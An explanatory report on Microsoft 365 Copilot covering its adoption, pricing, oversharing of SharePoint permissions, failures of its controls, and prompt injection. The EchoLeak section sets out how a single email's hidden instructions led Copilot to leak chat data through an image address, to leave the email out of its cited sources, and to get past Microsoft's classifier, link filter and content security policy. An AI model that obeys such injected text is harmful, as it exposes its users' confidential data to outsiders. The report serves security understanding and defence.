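# Microsoft 365 Copilot: adoption, oversharing and prompt-injection flaws

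## What is Microsoft 365 Copilot, what does it cost and who uses it?

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a paid AI assistant that works inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams. It is an add-on to Microsoft 365, a subscription that gives companies and public bodies those programs, email and file storage. Copilot generates its answers with large language models, which learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it. Microsoft announced it in March 2023, when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and has sold it to enterprises since 1 November 2023.

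Copilot can draft a memo or explain a spreadsheet formula like any general chatbot, but its selling point is that it also draws on the organisation's own emails, files, chats and meetings. An employee can ask it to summarise a long email thread in Outlook, build a chart in Excel or list what people promised to do in a Teams meeting. Employees can also ask questions in a chat window that covers all of these sources.

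### How a request becomes an answer

Suppose a purchasing manager asks Copilot, "What delivery dates did we agree with the new supplier?" A language model alone can't answer because it has no access to the company's email, so Copilot looks up relevant information before the model writes a response.

The request goes from the app to the Copilot service, which searches the Microsoft Graph, the service through which programs reach the emails, files, chats, calendars and contacts in a tenant (one organisation's separate space in Microsoft 365). The search runs under the manager's own permissions, so Copilot can read the supplier's contract if the manager can open it, and otherwise skips it. According to Microsoft's *Flexible Copilot plans for every organization*, Copilot follows the organisation's existing security settings. Part of the search relies on a semantic index, which matches passages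 by meaning, so a question about delivery dates can turn up an email about "shipments in week 12".

Copilot then sends the best matches and the manager's question to a language model. Fetching relevant material and sending it to the model with the request is called grounding. The model writes an answer based on this input, and Copilot returns it to the app.

Microsoft does not use prompts and responses to train the underlying models, so Copilot has to fetch the contract again the next time someone asks about it. Copilot does keep a log of prompts and responses, which the customer can search in a legal or compliance inquiry.

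Microsoft has since added to this basic path. The layer that supplies context is now called Work IQ and combines the semantic index with a memory of the user's style and habits. In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) described retrieval in several steps and said the data underlying Work IQ exceeded 17 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The basic order of events is still the same, and it gives rise to both of the product's main security problems. The permission check establishes only that a user may open a file, not that anyone intended them to. The model also reads fetched text alongside the user's request, so it may treat text in a stranger's email as an instruction.

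### Other products with the same name

Microsoft has been generous with the word Copilot, and figures for one product regularly turn up in discussions of another.

Copilot Chat comes at no extra cost with eligible Microsoft 365 plans. It answers questions using the web and files that the user uploads, and it includes some help in Outlook. Only the paid licence includes Work IQ and the ready-made agents Researcher and Analyst, according to the comparison table in the enterprise edition of Microsoft's *Flexible Copilot plans for every organization*. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps.) Consumer Copilot offers chat, search and shopping to private individuals. GitHub Copilot, which writes program code, is priced separately and had 4.7 million paying subscribers in January 2026.

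In the autumn of 2026 Microsoft combined chat, coding and its newer agents in what its chief executive, Satya Nadella, described as one product experience for both work and consumer users. This has made the work and consumer versions harder to distinguish, which complicates the usage figures below.

### Which model answers?

By January 2026 Microsoft had begun to include Anthropic's Claude models in Copilot alongside OpenAI's. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*, attributed this to Microsoft's wish to give users more choice and rely less on OpenAI. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the new E7 Microsoft 365 tier* reported that Claude reached the main chat window first for customers in Frontier, Microsoft's early-access program. By April the chat offered several models by default and automatically routed requests among them.

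Nadella said in October that 90% of Copilot queries use the automatic mode, which picks a model for each task based on quality, speed and cost (*Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Some of the work goes to Microsoft's own, cheaper models. In July Microsoft (2026) told investors that its MAI-Code-1-Flash delivers quality comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks at a much lower cost. Microsoft pays for the computing, so it has an interest in that comparison coming out well. The date of any Copilot test therefore matters a great deal, and consecutive answers may come from different models.

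### The launch

Microsoft announced Microsoft 365 Copilot in March 2023, let around 50 companies try it that spring, and then opened an invitation-only paid preview. In July, at its Inspire conference, it set the price at $30 per user per month on top of the Microsoft 365 subscription, as Windows Central reported in *Here's how much Microsoft 365 Copilot will cost your business*. That was a steep addition to an office subscription, and analysts knew of no volume discount.

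Foley (2023) reported in *Microsoft to start selling Microsoft 365 Copilot on November 1* that 600 companies were in the preview by September. The number later peaked at 800. Microsoft said in its release announcement that it had tens of thousands of users at firms such as Visa, General Motors and KPMG.

When general sales began on 1 November 2023, customers had to buy at least 300 seats, each a paid licence for one named user. A seat cost $30 a month with an annual commitment, so the smallest possible order was $108,000. There was no free trial, and buyers also needed one of the two large-company subscriptions, Microsoft 365 E3 or E5. The Excel version was still in preview on release day, according to *Ten things you need to know before buying Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Foley, 2023). In January 2024, Microsoft dropped the 300-seat minimum and opened sales to smaller businesses.

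### What it costs now

The enterprise price has not moved since 2023. Around it Microsoft has built a cheaper range for small firms and a more expensive bundle for large ones. These are the list prices in US dollars in late 2026, all per user per month:

| Plan | Intended for | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (add-on) | Enterprises | $30 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot Business (add-on) | Firms with up to 300 users | $21, or $18 in the first year if bought by 31 December 2026 |
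| Microsoft 365 Business Standard with Copilot | Firms with up to 300 users | $23.50 |
| Microsoft 365 Business Premium with Copilot | Firms with up to 300 users | $32 |
| Microsoft 365 E7 | Enterprises | $99 |

Microsoft once required customers to order Copilot for at least 300 users, but it now also sells a cheaper version, Copilot Business, for up to 300 users. The small-business bundles make this add-on look like a poor buy on its own. Business Standard with Copilot, which includes the Office programs, costs only $2.50 more than the list price of Copilot Business alone.

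E7 combines Copilot with the E5 subscription, a set of identity and security tools, and Agent 365, Microsoft's system for keeping track of a company's AI agents. Microsoft's *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust* says that $99 is less than the parts cost separately. A company that buys E7 mainly for its security tools still receives a Copilot licence for every user.

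### Paying by use

A licence still covers chat and the help inside Word or Excel, but Microsoft now charges separately for longer jobs that a user hands over entirely. Users do this mainly through Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out multi-step tasks and went on general sale in June 2026. Microsoft bills for these jobs in Copilot Credits. Licensing School's *Copilot Credits Guide July 2026* (2026) gives the pay-as-you-go price as one cent per credit.

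As of early December 2026, an administrator still has to switch this billing on. Microsoft plans to turn it on by default for new Copilot Business subscriptions, extra seats and upgrades bought through its reselling partners. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing Again, Citing Partner Feedback* that Microsoft first set the change for 2 November 2026, then for 1 December, and on 4 November postponed it to between January and March 2027.

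When it arrives, each user will have a default limit of 4,000 credits a month. At one cent per credit, that is $40 per user per month, nearly twice the licence's $21 list price. A firm with 100 users who all reached the limit would pay $4,000 a month for credits on top of $2,100 for licences. Customers pay only for the credits they use, and the partner can raise the limit, lower it or set it to zero.

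Microsoft's example of what $40 buys in Cowork, reported by Millward (2026) in *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing To Dec. 1*, is a month of weekly customer-meeting preparation, inbox sorting and sales-pipeline review, plus two responses to requests for proposals and one pitch deck. That makes about 15 jobs at a little under $3 each, which is very cheap labour if Cowork does them properly. The bigger problem for a small firm is that the bill becomes hard to predict, and the person who runs it up usually isn't the one who pays it. Microsoft's guide for administrators, *Managing AI experiences enabled by usage-based billing*, describes separate spending limits for groups and individuals, and email alerts as spending rises. A user who reaches the limit loses the metered services until the first of the next month.

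### How many people have it

For more than two years, Microsoft gave no total for paid seats. Microsoft (2026) announced 15 million on its January 2026 earnings call. The total was over 20 million in April and over 30 million in July, so the product gained about as many seats in the first half of 2026 as it had before then.

Those numbers are large for a $30 add-on but small compared with Microsoft's existing market. In January, Microsoft 365 had just over 450 million paid commercial seats, and Foley calculated that 3.33% of them had Copilot. *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) reports 470 million seats for late October. July's 30 million is between 6% and 7% of either total. The percentage is a little unfair to Microsoft, because its commercial seats include many frontline workers, such as shop and factory staff, for whom few employers would buy a writing assistant.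 It also excludes Copilot Chat, which, according to Microsoft, had "multiples more" users at work than the paid product in January.

In January, Greg DeMichillie of Directions on Microsoft, a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, told Foley that OpenAI had claimed roughly 35 million paying users without an Office suite to draw them in, and concluded that Office wasn't much of an advantage. The seat count has doubled in the six months since, so that judgement now looks too harsh. But several of the large customers Microsoft has named, including Accenture (over 740,000 seats), Infosys, Tata Consultancy Services, Wipro, Capgemini and HCLTech, make some of their money installing Microsoft software for clients, and have their own reasons to be seen using it. NHS England, which is rolling Copilot out to 505,000 clinicians and staff, and Volkswagen, which plans to give it to more than 330,000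 employees, are better evidence of ordinary demand.

Thirty million seats at $30 a month would bring in $10.8 billion a year, but not every customer pays $30. Foley mentions recent discounting, and small firms have a lower standard price.

### How many people use it

An employer may pay for a seat without the employee ever opening Copilot. Companies buy in bulk and commit for a year, so an unused licence stays in the count of paid seats until renewal. Some customers also delay using Copilot after buying it, or buy it for only a few departments, while they check which files their staff can reach. Chris Miller of ATB Technologies, which sells and sets up Microsoft products, advises clients to start with selected users and told Millward that with a wider rollout "80 percent of your users [could be] wasting your license". This is a salesman's estimate of what could happen, made while arguing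 for payment by use, but it describes the risk fairly.

Microsoft's own evidence on use is almost entirely growth rates. In January it reported that daily active users of Microsoft 365 Copilot had risen tenfold in a year. In April it said weekly engagement was at the same level as Outlook's, but did not define engagement. In July it said that customers now reach "high usage" within days of deployment, which used to take months. It defined high usage as more than 80% of a customer's users being active in a given month. Someone who asks Copilot one question in a month would seem to count as active.

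Microsoft gave no new seat total in October, as Millward (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. Nadella said instead that daily users had grown nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year. The growth is probably real, and it fits the larger orders. But Microsoft has not published the starting number of daily users, and Nadella gave the growth figures straight after describing the merged product for work and home, so it is unclear whether they include consumers. Nobody outside the company can work out from its disclosures what share of the 30 million seats is used on a normal working day.

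### Does it save time?

On the July call, Nadella said that an NHS trial of Copilot had saved employees an average of 43 minutes per day. He did not say how the trial measured the time saved or whether it compared Copilot users with anyone else. Both details matter because people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken them without help.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe, Immorlica and Stanton, 2025) reports a six-month randomised experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 firms. Some were randomly assigned a Copilot licence, and the researchers compared the two groups' recorded activity in Microsoft's programs. In the second half of the experiment, workers who used the tool spent two hours less on email each week than they otherwise would have, and they also worked less outside normal hours. About a fifth of those with a licence did not use it at all.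 Three of the four authors worked at Microsoft, but random assignment on this scale leaves less room for wishful thinking than a survey does. Their other main result was also unlikely to help Microsoft sell Copilot, since they found no change in the amount or mix of work that people did.

Saving two hours a week is more than enough to justify the price. That is almost nine hours a month, so a $30 monthly licence pays for itself if an hour of the employee's time is worth about $3.50. The main disagreement is over what happens to the saved time. The licence is a bargain if employees use it to do more or better work or to go home earlier, but if other small tasks fill the time, the employer won't see the benefit in its results.

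The UK Department for Business and Trade ran into this difficulty when it gave out 1,000 licences between October and December 2024, mostly to volunteers. It combined diaries and interviews with timed tasks that compared people with and without Copilot. Of the participants, 72% were satisfied or very satisfied with the tool. In the timed tasks, Copilot users summarised reports faster and better but saved very little time on emails. They finished PowerPoint slides about seven minutes sooner, but the slides were worse. In Excel they were slower and less accurate, although participants had reported in their diaries that Copilot saved them time on data analysis. The department's evaluation, published in 2025, found no robust evidence that the time savings had made staff more productive. The groups were small and the volunteers were presumably keen, so the exact minutes deserve little weight.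 The mismatch between the diaries and the timed tasks is more useful, and is a reason to treat the NHS figure with caution until its method is clear.

Copilot has also changed a great deal since both studies. The field experiment covered roughly the first year of sales, and the department's trial ended in December 2024, before Claude, automatic routing or Cowork were added. Since April 2026, the default in Word, Excel and PowerPoint has been Agent Mode, in which Copilot carries out several editing steps by itself. The poor Excel result is probably the most out of date. The experiment's finding about the amount of work is less likely to be out of date, since it depends as much on how an office organises its day as on how good the model is.

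## Why can Copilot show employees files they were not meant to see?

Copilot answers from files that the user already has permission to open, and in most organisations employees can open far more files than anyone intended. Oversharing means giving more people access to a file or site than its owner intended or the work requires. It is much older than Copilot, but for years it did little visible harm because an employee who could open the board's budget usually didn't know it existed. Now, if that employee asks Copilot a question about budgets, Copilot can find the file and use it in the answer.

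In March 2024, Microsoft told administrators that Copilot uses broadly shared files that users may not know about, so they might think Copilot is exposing those files. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) reported in December that security experts considered the risk behind the joke real, because employees have permission to see so much.

### How files end up open to everyone

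Most shared files in Microsoft 365 sit in SharePoint, which stores documents in sites, typically one per team or project. (An individual's own files sit in OneDrive.) People can set permissions on a whole site, a folder or a single file, which leaves plenty of room for mistakes. The usual causes appear in Microsoft's guidance and in alexpozin (2024), in *From Oversharing to Optimization*, a post on Microsoft's Copilot blog:

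- **"Everyone except external users".** This built-in group contains all of an organisation's own staff. Someone picks it to share a holiday calendar, and it is still there when the site later fills up with contracts.
- **Company-wide links.** These links work for anyone in the organisation who has them. In some tenants they are the default when an employee presses "Share".
- **Broken inheritance.** A folder normally takes its permissions from the site above it. Once someone gives the folder its own permissions, it stops following the site, so an administrator can lock down the site and leave the folder open.
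- **Sites without owners.** The person who ran the site has left or changed jobs, and nobody else knows who should have access.
- **Files without sensitivity labels.** A sensitivity label is a mark such as "Confidential", to which an organisation can attach encryption and access rules. Without one, those rules have nothing to act on.

Petri's *Copilot Didn't Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* adds that people who move departments keep their old access "for a while", and that nobody remembers to remove it.

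### The salary file

Suppose a company with 5,000 employees lists its salaries in a spreadsheet meant for 12 people in HR and senior management. Someone saved it years ago in a folder on the staff-handbook site, which "Everyone except external users" can read.

Before Copilot, the other 4,988 employees could have opened the spreadsheet, but they would have had to find the folder by chance or type the right words into SharePoint's search box, and few would have searched for a name like "Comp_review_v3_FINAL".

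Then the company buys Copilot. An analyst who is planning a new role asks, "What do we pay senior engineers?" Copilot searches by meaning and the analyst has permission to read the spreadsheet, so it replies with a salary range and a link to the file. The analyst has done nothing wrong, and Copilot hasn't bypassed any access controls. An outsider who manipulated the analyst's Copilot could get the same figures.

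Removing the group from the folder takes a minute, but finding that folder is hard because there are thousands of others, many of which are open to all staff for good reasons.

### Microsoft's clean-up plan

Microsoft published a deployment blueprint for this problem in late 2024, about a year after general sales of Copilot began. It has three phases: pilot, deploy and operate. *Episode 1* (Stout, 2025) gives the steps and durations for customers with the E3 subscription.

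The pilot takes two to four days. Administrators export a list of the 100 most visited SharePoint sites, check the sites for sensitive material and loose permissions, and let a small group of employees use Copilot with the low-risk sites. They also disable the "Everyone except external users" group and run their data-loss rules in simulation to see what the rules would catch before they block anything. The pilot is optional, and alexpozin expected many organisations to skip it.

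Over the next two to four weeks, administrators look for overshared sites across the whole tenant, ask site owners to review access, restrict the most critical sites, apply labels and start enforcing the data-loss rules. More staff then get Copilot, and it can search more widely. The operate phase starts with a month or more of work and continues indefinitely, because employees create new sites and links every day. Administrators schedule the reports, find owners for abandoned sites and delete old material.

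This is a sensible order, but the timetable looks optimistic for a large organisation with ten or twenty years of files. Dan Wilson, an analyst at Gartner, a research firm that advises IT departments, said that reducing the risks took "significantly greater" effort than most organisations deploying Copilot had planned for (Moore, 2025, *Gartner*).

### What the tools do and what they leave undone

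Access reports and site reviews are part of SharePoint Advanced Management, a set of administrator tools that now comes with Copilot licences. The sharing reports that Microsoft described in 2024 covered only the previous 28 days, so they would have missed the salary file, which someone had exposed years earlier. The newer permission reports in Stout's plan flag overshared sites and files however long ago they were shared. A report can show that 5,000 people have access, but someone still has to decide whether they should, so an administrator can send the site's owner an access review. The owner then removes the excess access or justifies it, which works if the site has an owner who knows what is in it.

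**Restricted SharePoint Search** is the quick option. Administrators choose up to 100 sites they have checked, and Copilot and company-wide search largely exclude the rest. According to Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search*, the setting takes effect within an hour. Users can still find files they have opened or edited, files colleagues have shared with them directly, and files from sites they visit often, up to a combined limit of 2,000 recent items. The setting also narrows search for employees without a Copilot licence. The analyst would no longer get the salaries from Copilot but, because the setting doesn't change permissions, could still open the spreadsheet from a link. Stout's plan switches the setting off in the deploy phase, so Copilot could again expose files whose permissions administrators haven't fixed by then.

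**Restricted Content Discovery** lets administrators hide chosen sites and leave the others searchable, which suits a company that already knows where its HR and legal files are. It too leaves permissions unchanged. It cannot cover OneDrive, and it does not stop Copilot from summarising a document that the user has open. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* warns that a change can take more than a week to reach search and Copilot on a site with over 500,000 items. The tool long exempted files that a user had recently viewed, edited or shared. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that it would close this gap by the end of the month.

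Microsoft warns in its documentation for both settings that Copilot's answers get worse as it has less to search. Restricted Access Control is stronger because it limits a site to a named group, which changes who can open the files. It would be too broad for the handbook site, since it would also lock 4,988 people out of the handbook.

In Purview, Microsoft's set of tools for classifying and protecting data, an administrator can create a data-loss rule that stops Copilot from using the content of anything with a particular label. If HR had labelled the spreadsheet "Confidential", such a rule would keep the salaries out of Copilot's answer. But Copilot could still cite the file, whose name might itself reveal confidential information, and the analyst could open it unless the label also encrypted it.

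Microsoft's documentation lists further gaps. The label rules cover emails only if sent on or after 1 January 2025, and don't cover calendar invitations. Purview can't scan files users upload to a prompt, and rule changes can take up to four hours to reach Copilot. The rules originally applied only to files in SharePoint and OneDrive. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* announced an extension to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files in any location, with the rollout due to finish by May 2026.

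The larger weakness is that these rules depend on labels, and a person who saves salary data in the staff-handbook folder probably hasn't labelled it either. Automatic labelling helps if it recognises the content. For Cowork, Microsoft plans a control that would also exclude unlabelled files and emails that its tools have already classified as sensitive. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives January 2027 as the estimated date.

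### When a control itself failed

In all the cases above, Copilot works as Microsoft designed it, but on at least two other occasions it did not, and customers who had set everything up correctly were still affected.

In the more recent failure, which Microsoft tracked as CW1226324, Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential even where a data-loss rule prohibited it. Customers reported this on 21 January 2026. In an advisory on 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders, and by 10 February a fix was rolling out. Microsoft told ITPro that users had written the emails themselves and that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* says that England's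 National Health Service flagged the fault internally, and that Microsoft had not said how many organisations were affected.

The rule exists to keep certain content away from the AI, whoever is asking, and it failed to do so. Microsoft's defence is partly fair, since reading a summary of your own email is not much of a leak, but once confidential text is in a Copilot answer, the user can easily paste it into a document for other people. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) also asked how Microsoft had tested the rule, because Sent Items is an obvious place to look for confidential emails.

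The earlier failure was in the audit log, which is supposed to list every file Copilot uses for an answer. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security-training company, noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without logging it. A user could cause this deliberately, but it also happened by chance. Korman reported it to Microsoft, which rated the flaw "important" and completed a fix on 17 August. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity had reported the same problem a year earlier.

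Microsoft did not give the flaw a CVE, the public identifier for a software vulnerability, and told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers. It reasoned that customers didn't have to do anything because the fix reached them automatically. That makes sense for most flaws, but this fix could not restore the missing log entries. If the company with the salary file wanted to know who had seen the figures through Copilot before August 2025, it would check the log and have no reason to suspect gaps.

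### How organisations reacted

The best-known reaction came on 29 March 2024, when the US House of Representatives banned staff from using Microsoft Copilot and had it removed from all House Windows devices. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) quoted the reason, the threat of "leaking House data to non-House approved cloud services". This concern about data leaving House systems had little to do with oversharing, and it applied particularly to the commercial version of Copilot. House administrators said they would look at a government version when one became available.

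Eighteen months later the House adopted Microsoft 365 Copilot. Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025) reported that up to 6,000 licences would be available for a year, after technical staff began testing in June. Committees that want licences must first write a plan for how they will use AI, according to the Committee on House Administration.

Many companies kept their Copilot deployments small, partly because of significant concerns about oversharing and security, and partly because they doubted its value. In August 2024, *Copilot for Microsoft 365* (Goss, Cain and Roth, 2024) summarised a Gartner survey in which 60% of respondents were running pilots and only 6% had finished one and were moving to a large deployment. Gartner's 2025 survey of 187 IT leaders still found 40% in the pilot stage. Some organisations gave Copilot only to low-risk, trusted users, which reduces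 the number of people who might find the salary file but leaves it open to everyone.

Firms that sell clean-up tools report more dramatic numbers. CoreView's *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* claimed in July 2026 that 66% of enterprises had delayed or cancelled Copilot over fears about SharePoint data. Microsoft passed 30 million paid seats that same month, so many of the delays must have been short or partial. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reported on a survey by Syskit, another such vendor, which found that only 43% of organisations with AI agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permissions review. That figure is easier to believe because the work is tedious, but Syskit has the same interest in the result.

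### Whose fault is it?

Petri's article blames employers for not looking after their permissions, since Copilot shows people what their employer has allowed them to see. There is good evidence for this. In a 2023 Gartner survey described by Wicks, Friedmann and Goss, almost 60% of respondents already counted oversharing, data loss and content sprawl among the biggest risks in their Microsoft 365 systems. Willison (2024), in *Top companies ground Microsoft Copilot over data governance concerns*, points out that companies had similar trouble more than twenty years ago with Google's search appliance for internal documents.

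The risk is older than Copilot, but that doesn't excuse Microsoft for making it much worse and charging $30 a month for the result. Overshared files had been partly protected by being hard to find, and Copilot removed that protection. Microsoft also designed the sharing system whose broad groups and links caused much of the trouble, and it was slow to supply remedies. In March 2024, four months after general sales began, its report on "Everyone except external users" was still in private preview, site access reviews were not yet available, and some of the tools needed a separate licence. The data-loss rule for Copilot became generally available only at the end of June 2025 (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat*, 2025). *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026* (Redmond, 2026) called the lack of guardrails at launch "staggering".

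Customers are responsible for their permissions, and those who bought Copilot without checking them took a risk that Microsoft had described in its guidance. But Microsoft is responsible for the default settings, and it could have limited Copilot's searches to sites that an administrator had approved. Restricted SharePoint Search does roughly this, but it is off by default. Turning it on would have made Copilot less impressive in its first weeks and probably harder to sell.

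## How could one email make Copilot leak a company's data?

Only a company's staff can ask its Copilot questions, but Copilot searches their mailboxes for answers, so an email from any outsider can reach the language model alongside contracts and salary files. If the email contains instructions, the model may follow them as if the user had given them, which is called indirect prompt injection. In June 2025 the startup Aim Security published an attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot. It named the attack EchoLeak, and the attacker only had to send one email to carry it out.

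### Why the model follows a stranger's instructions

After grounding, the model receives the user's question, the fetched emails and files, and Microsoft's standing instructions as one stream of text, and writes its answer as a continuation of that text.

Nothing in that stream reliably shows the model whose instructions to follow. A developer can put markers around the emails and instruct the model to treat everything between them as information only. This helps, but the markers are just more text, and the model usually but not always follows the instruction. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, compared such a system to "a person that does everything he reads" in an interview for *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025).

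The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form, for example in the surname box, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the surname to the database separately. Language models have no dependable equivalent, because they are useful only if they follow instructions written in ordinary prose. In 2026, the United Nations University still described the problem as unsolved across the industry.

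The victim of an indirect prompt injection is the user, who has done nothing unusual. People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which users persuade a chatbot to break its own rules.

### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three features that together let an attacker easily steal data from an AI system: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An injected instruction does limited harm if the system has nothing worth stealing or no way to send it out.

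Copilot reads private data because that is its selling point, and it reads untrusted content because outsiders can write to its users. It also had a less obvious way to get data out. It could not send an email on its own (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*), but it could write web addresses into its answers, and an address can carry data.

When a browser displays a picture from another website, it sends that site a request containing the picture's full address. The address can include extra text, just as a search page's address often includes the search term. If an attacker gets Copilot to put a salary into that extra text, the website's owner can read it in the server's log, even if the picture doesn't exist.

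Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, argues that Microsoft can realistically control only one of the three, the data's way out. That seems right, because a Copilot that couldn't read the company's files or its incoming email would hardly be worth $30 a month.

### Attacks before EchoLeak

Rehberger had already stolen data from Copilot in early 2024. In the attack described in Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, an email or shared document made Copilot search for other messages, such as one containing login codes, and hide their contents in a link, which the victim then had to click. In January 2024 Microsoft closed Rehberger's first report, which covered only part of the attack, as low severity within a day. It opened a case in February, after Rehberger demonstrated stealing sales figures from start to finish, and by July the attack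 no longer worked. Rehberger asked how Microsoft had fixed it and got no answer. In August, the month Rehberger published the attack, Michael Bargury demonstrated others at the hacker conference DEF CON, including a data theft that also needed a click. Willison (2024), in *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot*, found Bargury's attacks particularly concerning because Copilot was perhaps the most widely used chatbot of its type.

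### What happened in EchoLeak

Aim's researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot worked internally. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is their own account. The analyst who asked Copilot what senior engineers earn can illustrate the attack from the victim's side.

An email arrives from outside the company. It looks like dull office guidance on subjects such as leave and onboarding, and the analyst doesn't open it. Later, in the same chat as the salary question, the analyst asks Copilot how parental leave works. Copilot searches and finds the company's leave policy, along with the outside email, which also matches. Copilot sends both to the model, together with the earlier conversation about salaries.

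The model follows the instructions in the email. It finds the most sensitive information in its context, the salary range, and writes an answer containing an image whose address includes those figures. The analyst's browser automatically requests the image, which sends the figures to the attacker's server. The analyst sees at most what looks like a broken image. Copilot also doesn't list the email among its sources, because the email included an instruction not to.

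According to Ravia, the attack could take anything in the model's context at that moment, including the chat history, the emails and files fetched for the answer, and details such as the user's name. The attacker could not browse the company's files at will. Copilot stayed within the analyst's permissions while acting on the attacker's instructions.

### The three barriers

Microsoft had anticipated much of this and put three barriers in the way.

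Microsoft's XPIA (cross-prompt injection attack) classifier is a filter meant to catch malicious instructions before they reach the model. Cross-prompt injection is Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection. Aim's email read like a message to the employee rather than to an AI, and the filter let it through. Such attacks are hard to filter because much office email consists of one person telling another what to do. Ravia adds that developers lack good collections of real attacks to train a filter on. Willison is suspicious of such filters in general and considers a 95% detection rate a failing grade in web security. An attacker whose email is blocked can reword it and send it again.

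In case an instruction got past the classifier, Copilot also removed from its answers any links and images that pointed to outside websites, so that stolen data could not be sent out in a web address. This link redaction caught the usual way of writing a link or image but missed a less common one.

The last barrier was the content security policy, a web page's list of the addresses from which a browser may load images and other material. Copilot's list had almost 30 entries, nearly all for Microsoft's own services and none for an attacker's website. But one entry was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch material from other websites on request. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams passed the request on to the attacker with the data in it. This required no action from the victim, unlike a similar route through SharePoint that Aim had found first, which would have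 required the victim to accept an invitation.

Only the classifier's failure has much to do with AI. The incomplete link filter and the overly broad list of trusted addresses are ordinary web-security mistakes, and Microsoft could have avoided both without knowing how to make a model ignore instructions in an outsider's email. If either safeguard had worked, the data would have stayed inside the company even though the model followed those instructions.

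### Five months to a fix

Aim Labs, the company's research group, reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft tried to fix it in April and found further problems in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft finished the patch that month. The fix was on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim and Microsoft disclosed the flaw on 11 June under the identifier CVE-2025-32711.

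Gruss called five months "on the (very) high side" and said Microsoft had needed time to find the right teams and teach them about a new type of problem. That explanation is less convincing because Rehberger had spent much of the previous year reporting a closely related problem.

Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real company. Microsoft said in its disclosure that there had been no exploitation, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded none. Microsoft was well placed to check because the stolen data would have passed through its own Teams service. Customers would have had more difficulty checking because Copilot's audit log had gaps until August 2025.

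Aim discovered EchoLeak, though some summaries credit Pavan Reddy and Aditya Sanjay Gujral of George Washington University, who wrote their case study after the disclosure and based it on Aim's account. The study's full title calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit. Aim's attack did work on the product Microsoft was selling, but the title doesn't mean that criminals used it.

### Why it has two severity scores

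Security teams rank flaws with CVSS, a severity scale from 0 to 10. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3, which counts as critical. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, which is merely high. The two sets of ratings appear in GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of flaws:

| Rating | Microsoft | US database |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the attack | Low | Low |
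| Account needed by the attacker | None | None |
| Action needed from the user | None | None |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | High |
| Effect beyond the flawed component | Yes | No |
| Ability to alter data | Low | None |
| **Score** | **9.3** | **7.5** |

Microsoft and the database agree that the attack was easy and the potential leak serious. They disagree mainly about what CVSS calls scope, which is whether the damage spreads beyond the component containing the flaw. Microsoft decided that it did, presumably because the flaw was in Copilot while the data belonged to mailboxes and SharePoint sites. The database treated everything as one system. Changing the scope rating alone raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6.

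The rest of the gap comes from the attacker's ability to alter data, which Microsoft rated low instead of none, perhaps because the email dictated part of Copilot's answer. Neither organisation explains its ratings in the entry, but Microsoft's fit the attack better, and a company has little motive to exaggerate a flaw in its own product.

### Was it really "zero-click"?

A zero-click attack does not require the victim to open a message, follow a link or approve anything. EchoLeak meets that definition as far as the email is concerned. But SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that the email did nothing until the user asked Copilot about a subject it covered. Aim's demonstration video also shows the victim typing a question. Goldman's article instead gives the impression that Copilot scans emails in the background and acts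 on what it finds.

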